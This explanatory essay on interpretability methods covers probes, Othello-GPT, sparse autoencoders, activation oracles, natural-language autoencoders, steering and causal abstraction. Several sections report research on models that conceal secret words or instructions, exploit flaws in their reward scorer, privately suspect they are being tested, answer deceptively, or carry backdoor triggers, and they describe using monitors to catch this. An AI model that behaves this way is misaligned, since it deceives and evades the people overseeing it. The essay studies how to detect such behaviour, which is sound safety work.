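Linear probes get 0 bits from the raw inputs, even though a threshold can be right in three cases out of four, because V-information scores the probabilities a probe assigns. A linear probe that assigns high probability to the right answer in those three cases will also assign high probability to the wrong answer in the fourth. The best score comes from assigning 50% every time, which a probe could do without the inputs.

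When the family contains every possible decoder, V-information is the same as mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase V-information, as the hidden layer does here, although it never increases mutual information. An encrypted file has almost no V-information about its contents for a family of decoders that lack the key.

This makes precise the idea that information is explicit for a particular reader, but it doesn't determine which family to choose. Researchers often choose linear probes because the next layer of a network also starts by taking weighted sums, so a unit in that layer could decode whatever a linear probe can.

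### Othello-GPT

The best-known disagreement over probes concerned a network that plays Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player captures opposing discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own, and the captured discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6", without showing it the board or the rules.

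After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li's team then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% they got on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. They were still wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained network, so the probes' extra capacity alone couldn't explain their accuracy. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board,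 but nonlinearly.

They also tested whether this representation affected the network's moves. They would pick one square, say a white disc on E6, and change the activations until the probe reported it as black:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the activations x instead of the weights. The researchers repeated the change in successive layers, because later layers would otherwise pick up the original board from unedited activations. If the network uses this representation to predict moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

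After the edit, the network's predictions mostly matched the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both legal moves the network left out and illegal ones it included. Without the edit, its predictions had 2.72 mistakes when judged against the altered board. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

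Nanda and colleagues then studied the same network, but labelled each disc by its owner rather than by its colour. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with these labels, but never more than 75% accurate with the colour labels.

The reason is again exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. So its colour depends on whether two facts match, which no linear threshold on those facts can determine. The linear probes could still identify the empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear colour probes achieved.

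In programming terms, the first researchers were looking for a variable called `disc_is_black` in a program that stored `disc_is_mine`. They were right that colour was not linearly decodable. But a linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable, so its failure doesn't show that the network uses a complicated format.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations:

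x ← x + αd

This single addition in each layer led to 0.10 mistakes per position, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc led to 0.02 mistakes, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

The researchers could partly trace how the network arrived at this format. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. When a move filled a square, heads in the first layer wrote a signal that pointed, on average, about 150 degrees away from that square's "empty" direction. As a result, a probe could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy before the first layer had finished.

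Towards the end of a game, however, the correct list of legal moves was often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board was. The network must have had a way of finding moves without the complete board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 mistakes on average, so the network was still using the board.

### Lines, circles and curves

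In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that features are directions in activation space and considered it unproven. Wang and colleagues now state it more broadly, as the idea that concepts form linear subspaces, which can have more than one dimension.

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On an ideal circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next. To test whether the day is Monday, a linear probe can take the dot product of the model's state and Monday's position, which gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 then picks out Monday. The same method works for every other day, so each day is linearly decodable even though no single direction represents the day of the week. The circle also makes arithmetic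 convenient, because moving two days ahead is a rotation of about 103 degrees. When Engels's team edited positions on the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly.

Some representations are curved in other ways. An October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found geometric structure behind how a language model performs a counting task. Other representations are genuinely nonlinear. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a list could store the items at different scales, so that the size of a signal, as well as its direction, showed an item's place in the list. No fixed linear subspace holds a given item in such a network.

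By 2025, searches of large language models, mostly with linear tools, had found no comparable case, but those tools keep improving. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how small changes to a layer's activations affect the model's later outputs and averages these estimates into one linear map per layer. Researchers use these maps to read out the concepts the model is working with. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described a version that filters out noisy estimates. It still uses a single linear map per layer, and in their preliminary tests it revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

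The evidence so far suggests that language models usually represent information in linear subspaces, of which single directions are the simplest case. An apparent exception may turn out to be linear under different labels, as happened with Othello-GPT, so it makes sense to check other labels before concluding that a representation is nonlinear.

### Making a list without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover a network's variables when nobody has a concept in mind. An autoencoder has an encoder, which converts its input into a code, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. For activations h, a typical sparse autoencoder computes

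f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The code f usually has many more entries than h, to allow for superposition. Each entry has its own direction, a column of W_d with length 1. The first part of the loss is the error in rebuilding h. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes large codes, which pushes most entries to zero.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty helps. The three directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ point 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. If only the first feature is present, the codes (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all rebuild the state perfectly. Their totals are 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct. (It also distorts the answer a little. With λ = 0.1, the best value for the first entry is 0.95.)

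The same penalty can produce entries that don't correspond to single features. If the first two features are present together, the correct code has a total of 2. But w₁ + w₂ also has length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare entry could give that combination its own direction and describe the state with a total of 1. If the pair occurs often enough, training will favor this. A list from a sparse autoencoder therefore depends on the data, the number of entries and the penalty, as well as on the network.

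People still have to work out what each entry stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that this can be difficult and that the lists have unpredictable gaps. In one test it describes, an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a model. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a flaw in the scoring, and access to it did not reliably help the agent.

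The hope that such lists would lead to a complete account of a network has faded. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving particular safety problems. But work on sparse autoencoders continues. Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a version in *Circuits Updates* in June 2026 that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation.

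### Asking a language model to read activations

Another approach is to use a language model as the decoder. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The oracle receives a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" along with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

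h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's instructions, and others were questions about whether a text had a certain property. In a third type, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations it received.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. On a test of secret instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

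The open oracles have billions of weights, while a linear probe on the same activations has only thousands, so the worry about powerful decoders applies fully to the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* describes one way the problem could arise, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and then answers from that text. Its answer would not show that the model under study had drawn the same conclusion.

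Karvonen's team partly addressed this by training models on made-up facts about 100 fictional people and then giving them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". Reconstructing that text would not reveal Maria's favourite food. The oracles had learned from the original models, which lacked these facts, so they could not have known the answers. They correctly answered about 14% of questions about the facts for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder on the open models. The activations must therefore have contained some of the information, although the oracles were usually wrong. They also tend to answer even when they have little evidence, because their training did not teach them to express doubt.

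### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't. They consist of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short explanation z in English. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

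‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. According to *Anthropic's natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, researchers use reconstruction as the measure because they don't know what an activation really encodes and can't check an explanation directly.

The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Its autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require readable English, and some early versions wrote garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They also penalized large departures from the style of these descriptions.

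This method has produced useful leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This clue led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

In the test with the chocolate recipes, agents with a natural-language autoencoder could find the root cause of the problem without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights held the same knowledge. The researchers think the method extracted what the model knew, but it is less clear how much of that information was in the particular activation and how much the verbalizer supplied.

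### How researchers check the explanations

The two copies might develop a private code, so that the reconstructor interprets explanations differently from a human reader. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor used seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

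Even so, the explanations contain many false statements. For example, one explanation wrongly stated that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to identify which ones were false.

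Even a false detail can help reconstruction. The name of a chronicle that isn't in the text may still indicate that the subject is Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader (2026)* tests individual claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In one case it describes, reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining (2026)* makes the broader objection in its title that a text can identify an activation without explaining what the model is doing.

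Longer training doesn't necessarily help. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen reduced the problem by changing how the verbalizer is trained. A separate model learns the range of activations that would fit an explanation, and the verbalizer's reward depends on how likely the real activation is under that model. Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that results on all its tests improved early in training, but that results on some tests of a model's hidden knowledge or dishonesty later got worse.

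Changing a model's activations tests an explanation more strongly than reconstructing them does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they made this difference large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts succeeded.

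Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check, because nobody can look up the true answer. The explanations sometimes suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested although it had not said so. To check this, the researchers changed conditions that should make such a suspicion more or less likely. Testing came up in the explanations more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It came up in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never raised the possibility itself. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, where both flagged transcripts were about designing tests. The method can therefore show that suspicion is higher in one setting than another, but its percentages don't estimate how strongly the model suspects anything.

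### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team has therefore turned towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months, and Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on text-based tools.

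Such monitors are increasingly needed because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This caution seems right, particularly when a monitor finds nothing. Investigators can follow up a suspicious explanation, as they did with the Russian replies, and discard it if the evidence doesn't support it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. A verbalizer built from that model could then produce a fluent explanation that leaves the trigger out.

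## Testing whether the network uses the information

Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit to the small network that computes exclusive-or (XOR):

h₃ = ReLU(x₁)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0 × h₃

The new unit, h₃, copies the first input, x₁, so a probe can recover x₁ from it without error. But its outgoing weight is zero, so h₃ cannot affect the output. Overwriting it with 5 would change the probe's prediction but not y. Programmers call this a dead variable, one that a program sets but never reads, and an optimizing compiler would delete it. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that information in one brain area is not usable in another if it cannot travel there, however easy it would be to decode.

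The zero is easy to see in this network, but a unit in a large network may have thousands of small outgoing weights whose effects partly cancel. Researchers therefore use experiments to test whether a large network uses the information. They remove the information, replace it with information from another input, or push it towards a different value, and then check what the network does.

### Removing information

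Suppose a probe has found a property along a direction u of length 1. To remove it, researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then u·h = 2 and h′ = h − 2u = (0.8, −0.6), so u·h′ = 0. Every other input also gives 0 after this step, so a probe along u now has the same output for all of them. The researchers then run the remaining layers from h′ and compare the result with the original output.

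A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection keeps training probes and removing their directions until linear probes do no better than guessing. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) lists this method alongside LEACE, which also removes linearly decodable information, and amnesic probing, which measures how much removing the information hurts a model's performance. The researchers who introduced amnesic probing in 2021 found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily correlate with how much the model relies on the property, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

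If the output changes, the removal may have damaged something else. In the example of three features in two dimensions, removing the first feature's direction also shortens the other two by 13%. Researchers often remove random directions for comparison.

If the output stays the same after a property is removed, the network may still use that property, because a copy could survive at another position or in a form that linear probes miss. The effect of a removal also depends partly on how the rest of the network responds, since later parts can compensate. Hu and colleagues compare this to experiments on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

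### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces a state with one from another run:

1. Run the network on a source input and save the activations at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run it on a target input, but overwrite the activations there with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers continue, and check whether the output has moved towards the source's output.

The network produced the new state itself, although that state may never occur alongside the target's other states. If the output changes, the state affects the answer. But a patch carries over every difference between the two inputs at that position, so researchers choose inputs that differ in as few ways as possible. Hu and colleagues warn that results can also depend on how researchers alter the input and score the output.

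Steering changes one property and tries to leave everything else alone. If a linear probe with weights w currently reads ζ from the activations z, and the researchers want it to read ζ*, they can set

z′ = z + ((ζ* − ζ)/‖w‖²)w

This changes the reading by exactly ζ* − ζ, because w·w = ‖w‖². The researchers then check whether the network behaves as if the property had changed. Success shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that it normally does, since a large change can create states that never arise in ordinary use. Failure may only mean that they chose the wrong direction, layer or strength.

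The experiment itself can also go wrong. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a probe that predicted a language model's answer while the model was still reasoning in writing. The first experiment steered the model along the probe's direction, but a check on the setup failed, so the result could not show whether the model used this information. A later experiment swapped internal states instead. This often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The swapped states apparently influenced what the model was about to write more than what it would conclude.

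### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and keeps a state for each. Another state, the CLS token, collects information from the patches and provides the answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count one to ten black shapes, and it made no errors on new images.

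One experiment used an image of two shapes, A and B, and a copy with B erased, so shape A looked the same in both. In the middle layers, patching A's state from the run on the two-shape image into the run on the one-shape image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes could not read the count accurately from the shapes' states in these layers. In the final layers, the probes read the count correctly more than 90% of the time, but patching those states no longer had any effect.

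Probes could also read the CLS token before it affected the answer. They reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern.

They tentatively suggest that, in the middle layers, the network is still reading from the shapes and writing to the CLS token. A count patched into the token then would not last, and by the final layers the network would already have used the shapes' states. Timing also mattered for the delivery robot, where overwriting `battery_level` too late changed only the panel.

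The network cannot have used information that was absent from the shapes' states. The probes may have tested for the wrong variable, as the first Othello-GPT probes did. They tested for an exact count, but the states may have held something cruder, such as whether there were other shapes nearby. When the source image had three shapes and the target had one, patching the shape they shared raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

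### Parents of concepts

Language models know that Tokyo is in Japan and that a dolphin is a mammal. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that represent such "parent" concepts in four models. To decode the parent of Tokyo, they chose the concept whose direction had the largest dot product with the model's state for "Tokyo". To steer the model, they subtracted the direction for the true parent and added the direction for another:

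h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

where β sets the strength. They counted the edit as successful if the model then considered the new parent more likely than the old one. To make sure that their method did not just memorize examples, they fitted it on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For places, for instance, they held out Asia and Africa.

The table shows the results for two of the models, as percentages of successful cases.

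| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: decoded | Llama 3.2 3B: steered | Qwen3 14B: decoded | Qwen3 14B: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 76 | 63 | 76 | 55 |
| Research topics | 69 | 14 | 58 | 12 |
| People | 92 | 69 | 85 | 25 |
| Organizations | 96 | 75 | 90 | 46 |
| Organisms | 90 | 65 | 80 | 12 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, edits along the chosen directions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for equally large edits in random directions, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. Directions fitted on one domain often still decoded parents in another, but steering with them worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains.

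Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the models answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so Qwen3 14B must have had some usable state for each fact. The weak steering suggests that its answers depend mostly on something other than the directions used to decode the parent, or that the edits were a poor way to change them. The model may still use the hierarchy.

Some edits changed the region and continent as well as the country. When the researchers changed the parent of Tiberias, a city in Israel, to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also rated Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across similar edits, the country changed as intended only 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. It would be surprising for the continent to change more often than the country if the model had worked out one from the other, so the model may not be working its way up a stored tree,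 even though the Tiberias result looks as if it is.

### A truth direction in pieces

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a direction that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. When they compared a true statement with a false one, the reading along the direction was higher for the true one about 98% of the time. Removing the whole direction from one layer changed 18% of the model's answers. The direction therefore had some effect, but most answers did not depend on it at that layer.

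The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activations into 16,384 features, each with a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ. They ranked the features by how closely dᵢ aligned with the truth direction, and separately by how much small changes in fᵢ shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

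Next, they removed chosen features from the activations:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed about 12% of the answers. Removing the 16 features closest to the truth direction changed only 6%, even though it took away more of the activations and moved the probe's reading further. Removing random features changed 1%. The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so the differences were not caused by the model breaking down.

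None of this made the model honest. In one test with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to have pushed the model towards saying "True" rather than controlled whether it told the truth. If they had controlled that, removing them might have changed many answers in both directions. Tiwari and colleagues studied only one model and one layer in detail, and they do not claim to have found a general mechanism for deception.

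### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

A probe can also succeed by reading something that merely accompanies the property. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, separate three claims that researchers might make about a probe:

- **Weak decodability:** the probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe still works after researchers change the part of the input that the property depends on.
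- **Steerability:** pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as if the property had changed.

They tested these on π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. The property was task progress, defined as the fraction of time remaining. If a task takes T steps, progress at step t is 1 − t/T, so it falls from 1 to 0.

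A linear probe on an early layer explained 95% of the variation in this number. The researchers then changed the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", but kept the images the same. An arm that has nearly finished moving the pear has made little progress with the apple, yet the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently learned to recognize from the images how far the movement had gone.

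The researchers trained another probe on a later layer and included examples with swapped instructions, labelling those examples as having made no progress. This probe responded to the swaps but explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary runs. They count this as strong decodability. The evidence is weaker than their definition suggests, because the probe was trained on swapped instructions and might have learned to detect mismatches between instruction and scene.

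The researchers tried to steer the model by using the early layer's probe to add 0.2 to its apparent progress, but probes on later layers read the same progress as before. The arm's planned movements also did not come closer to those that should follow later in the task. This does not rule out that the model uses progress in some other form, because the researchers edited only one early layer, along a direction read mostly from the images.

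The probe can help an engineer monitor the robot even if the robot never uses the decoded information. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned the probe into an alarm that goes off when the decoded progress falls too far behind the usual schedule. The alarm was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures.

A property can also be readable across many layers but have its main effect in one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, one direction separated the relevant inputs over a wide range of early layers. Intervening along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5. The probe narrowed the search but could not show which layer had the largest effect.

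### Conditions for representation

These experiments separate claims that philosophers also want to keep apart. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
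3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

She divides a network at the activations being studied into an upstream part, which produces them, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. A probe tests whether the activations contain the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers remove the information in the form that the downstream part reads, changing as little else as possible, and check whether performance drops.

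Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the relevant state from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical. In another sentence, where the state correctly indicates a noun, changing it to "verb" should cause an error. Representation can then explain a system's failures as well as its successes.

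Yetman replaces the requirement that a system use the information with three more detailed conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. For example, someone who can only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk has information about the streets but can't exploit it. The map also carries information about the printer's ink, but it doesn't represent the ink for its owner unless they do something that depends on the ink.

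Yetman objects to making representation relative to one task, because a map of Toronto should help explain how someone finds their way between any two places in the city. He also leaves out Harding's misrepresentation condition. A map that is correct only about the highways works well for a driver who stays on them, and someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. These cases are a good reason not to equate misrepresentation with failure, but Harding can accept that. Her condition requires only that a state can be wrong, and without some account of error it would be hard to tell a mistaken state from a correct one with different content.

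The copied input in h₃ meets only the information condition. Task progress in the robot model also meets that condition, but the steering experiment did not show whether it meets any of the others.

### Causal abstraction

A program has many variables, and a network might contain states for several of them without combining them as the program does. Causal abstraction tests the whole program at once. Let L be the network and H a simpler program that might describe it. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use two translations. One, τ, turns the network's states into values of the program's variables, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the program. The program is an abstraction of the network if

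τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives all the values that result. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and then running the program. In the simplest case, each variable in the program corresponds to its own group of units.

Here is a simplified version of an example that Geiger and colleagues discuss. The task is to compare two pairs of inputs and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A program could do it like this:

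```
left_same = (x1 == x2)
right_same = (x3 == x4)
answer = (left_same == right_same)
```

The proposed network, for inputs of 0 or 1, is

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

g₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), g₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = |g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − g₄|

where two more ReLU units can compute the absolute value. The translation treats `left_same` as true when g₁ and g₂ are equal, `right_same` as true when g₃ and g₄ are equal, and `answer` as true when y = 0.

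An interchange intervention is a patch whose result we can predict from the program. For example, the target could be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Run | g₁, g₂ | g₃, g₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | false |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | false |
| Target with g₁, g₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | true |

In the program, this swap changes `left_same` from true to false. Since `right_same` is also false in the target, the program predicts the answer will become true, and it does. Both original answers were false, so the result could not have come from copying the source's answer.

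The swap also rules out the interpretation that g₁ and g₂ store a copy of x₁, because x₁ is 1 in both runs and swapping it should change nothing. Researchers repeat such tests over many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy. Here it is 100% across all 256 combinations of target and source.

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. In the earlier example, the features "French" (F) and "cooking" (C) shared two units, a₁ = 0.7F + 0.7C and a₂ = 0.7F − 0.7C. An English recipe gives (0.7, −0.7), and a French novel gives (0.7, 0.7). Copying the novel's first unit into the recipe's state changes nothing, because the values are the same, and copying the second produces the state for a French novel, which changes the genre as well as the language. To change only the language, a researcher has to calculate F and C from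 the recipe's units, replace F with the novel's value, and convert back to unit values. This gives (1.4, 0), the state for a French recipe.

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find such a change of coordinates. Geiger and colleagues report that it found the two-comparison program in a network trained on this task. They had not found the program when they assigned its variables directly to groups of units, but they did after rotating the activations.

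If the inputs and outputs already have meanings, a successful match between the program and the network also helps determine what the states between them represent. But most matches are imperfect. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and gives the wrong answer. Researchers could say that the network misrepresented the pair, or they could add an exception to the program so that it matches the network perfectly and no longer implies a misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues recognize that calling the case a mistake requires some reason to prefer the simpler program, even though it describes the network less accurately.

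### When the translation does the work

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the translation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues use this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* to prove the result mentioned earlier, that any program can match any network that solves the program's task and meets some mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs lead to different states in every layer, that each layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the program's steps fit into the network's layers.

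Roughly, the trick works because the network has a distinct state for every input, so the translation can identify the input and assign whatever values the program would have computed. After a swap, it can produce a state that leads to the output the program predicts. The translation acts like a probe that computes the answer itself.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed program had one variable, the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear translation matched this program to the networks with random weights mentioned earlier, and also to trained models that were too small to have learned the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, linear translations matched the program almost perfectly only at the end of training, and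 the match improved roughly as the model did.

Researchers who allow only linear translations may miss variables that the network stores in another way, but if they allow any translation, they learn nothing about the network from succeeding. Even the location of a variable can depend on the kind of translation. In a small network for comparing pairs, the comparisons seemed harder to find in the third layer with linear translations, but were equally easy to find in every layer with nonlinear ones.

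Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, such a network does implement the program in a minimal sense, because the translation would let someone control the network exactly as the program describes. But the match lacks explanatory value. A good explanation of what a network does should predict its behaviour in new cases, so the translation should work for inputs other than those used to find it, and it should use states that are "native to how the system works".

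Sutter and colleagues' own results support the first constraint. A nonlinear translation failed when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. If it had found the variable for word order, it should have worked with any names.

### Does explicit format come back in?

Restricting causal abstraction to linear translations requires researchers to decide what makes information explicit before they study what a network uses. The method had seemed to make that decision unnecessary. The restriction requires a value to be recoverable with little computation, much as the process view does, and each variable to have a separate part of the state, much as Steiner does. Researchers who find a variable this way have shown that the network uses it, but they assumed from the start that its format would be explicit.

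Restricting the decoder also makes error possible. An unrestricted decoder never makes a mistake about a property that a state fully determines. Baker and colleagues point out that if only linearly decodable information counts as usable, even the best allowed decoder can be wrong, and we might call its mistakes misrepresentations. For example, the best linear threshold on the raw XOR inputs gets one of the four cases wrong. The mistake is the network's, and not just the decoder's, only if the network reads the inputs in the same way.

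Information can meet Geiger and colleagues' constraints without being explicit for the next layer. A network might, for example, encrypt the order of the names, and its later layers might decrypt it before using it. The right translation would be complicated, but it would work for new names, and the encrypted state would be native to the system because the system's own layers read it. The network would use the information, but a linear search could miss it.

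Geiger and colleagues also expect that they and other researchers will sometimes need to consider more complex formats. Researchers should then choose a translation based on evidence of how later layers read the state, as well as on the translation's score. A comparison with an untrained network can show how much of that score the translation would achieve even if the network had learned nothing. Linear translations need this check too, because some that Sutter and colleagues tested scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

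## Whether a trained network represents its goals explicitly

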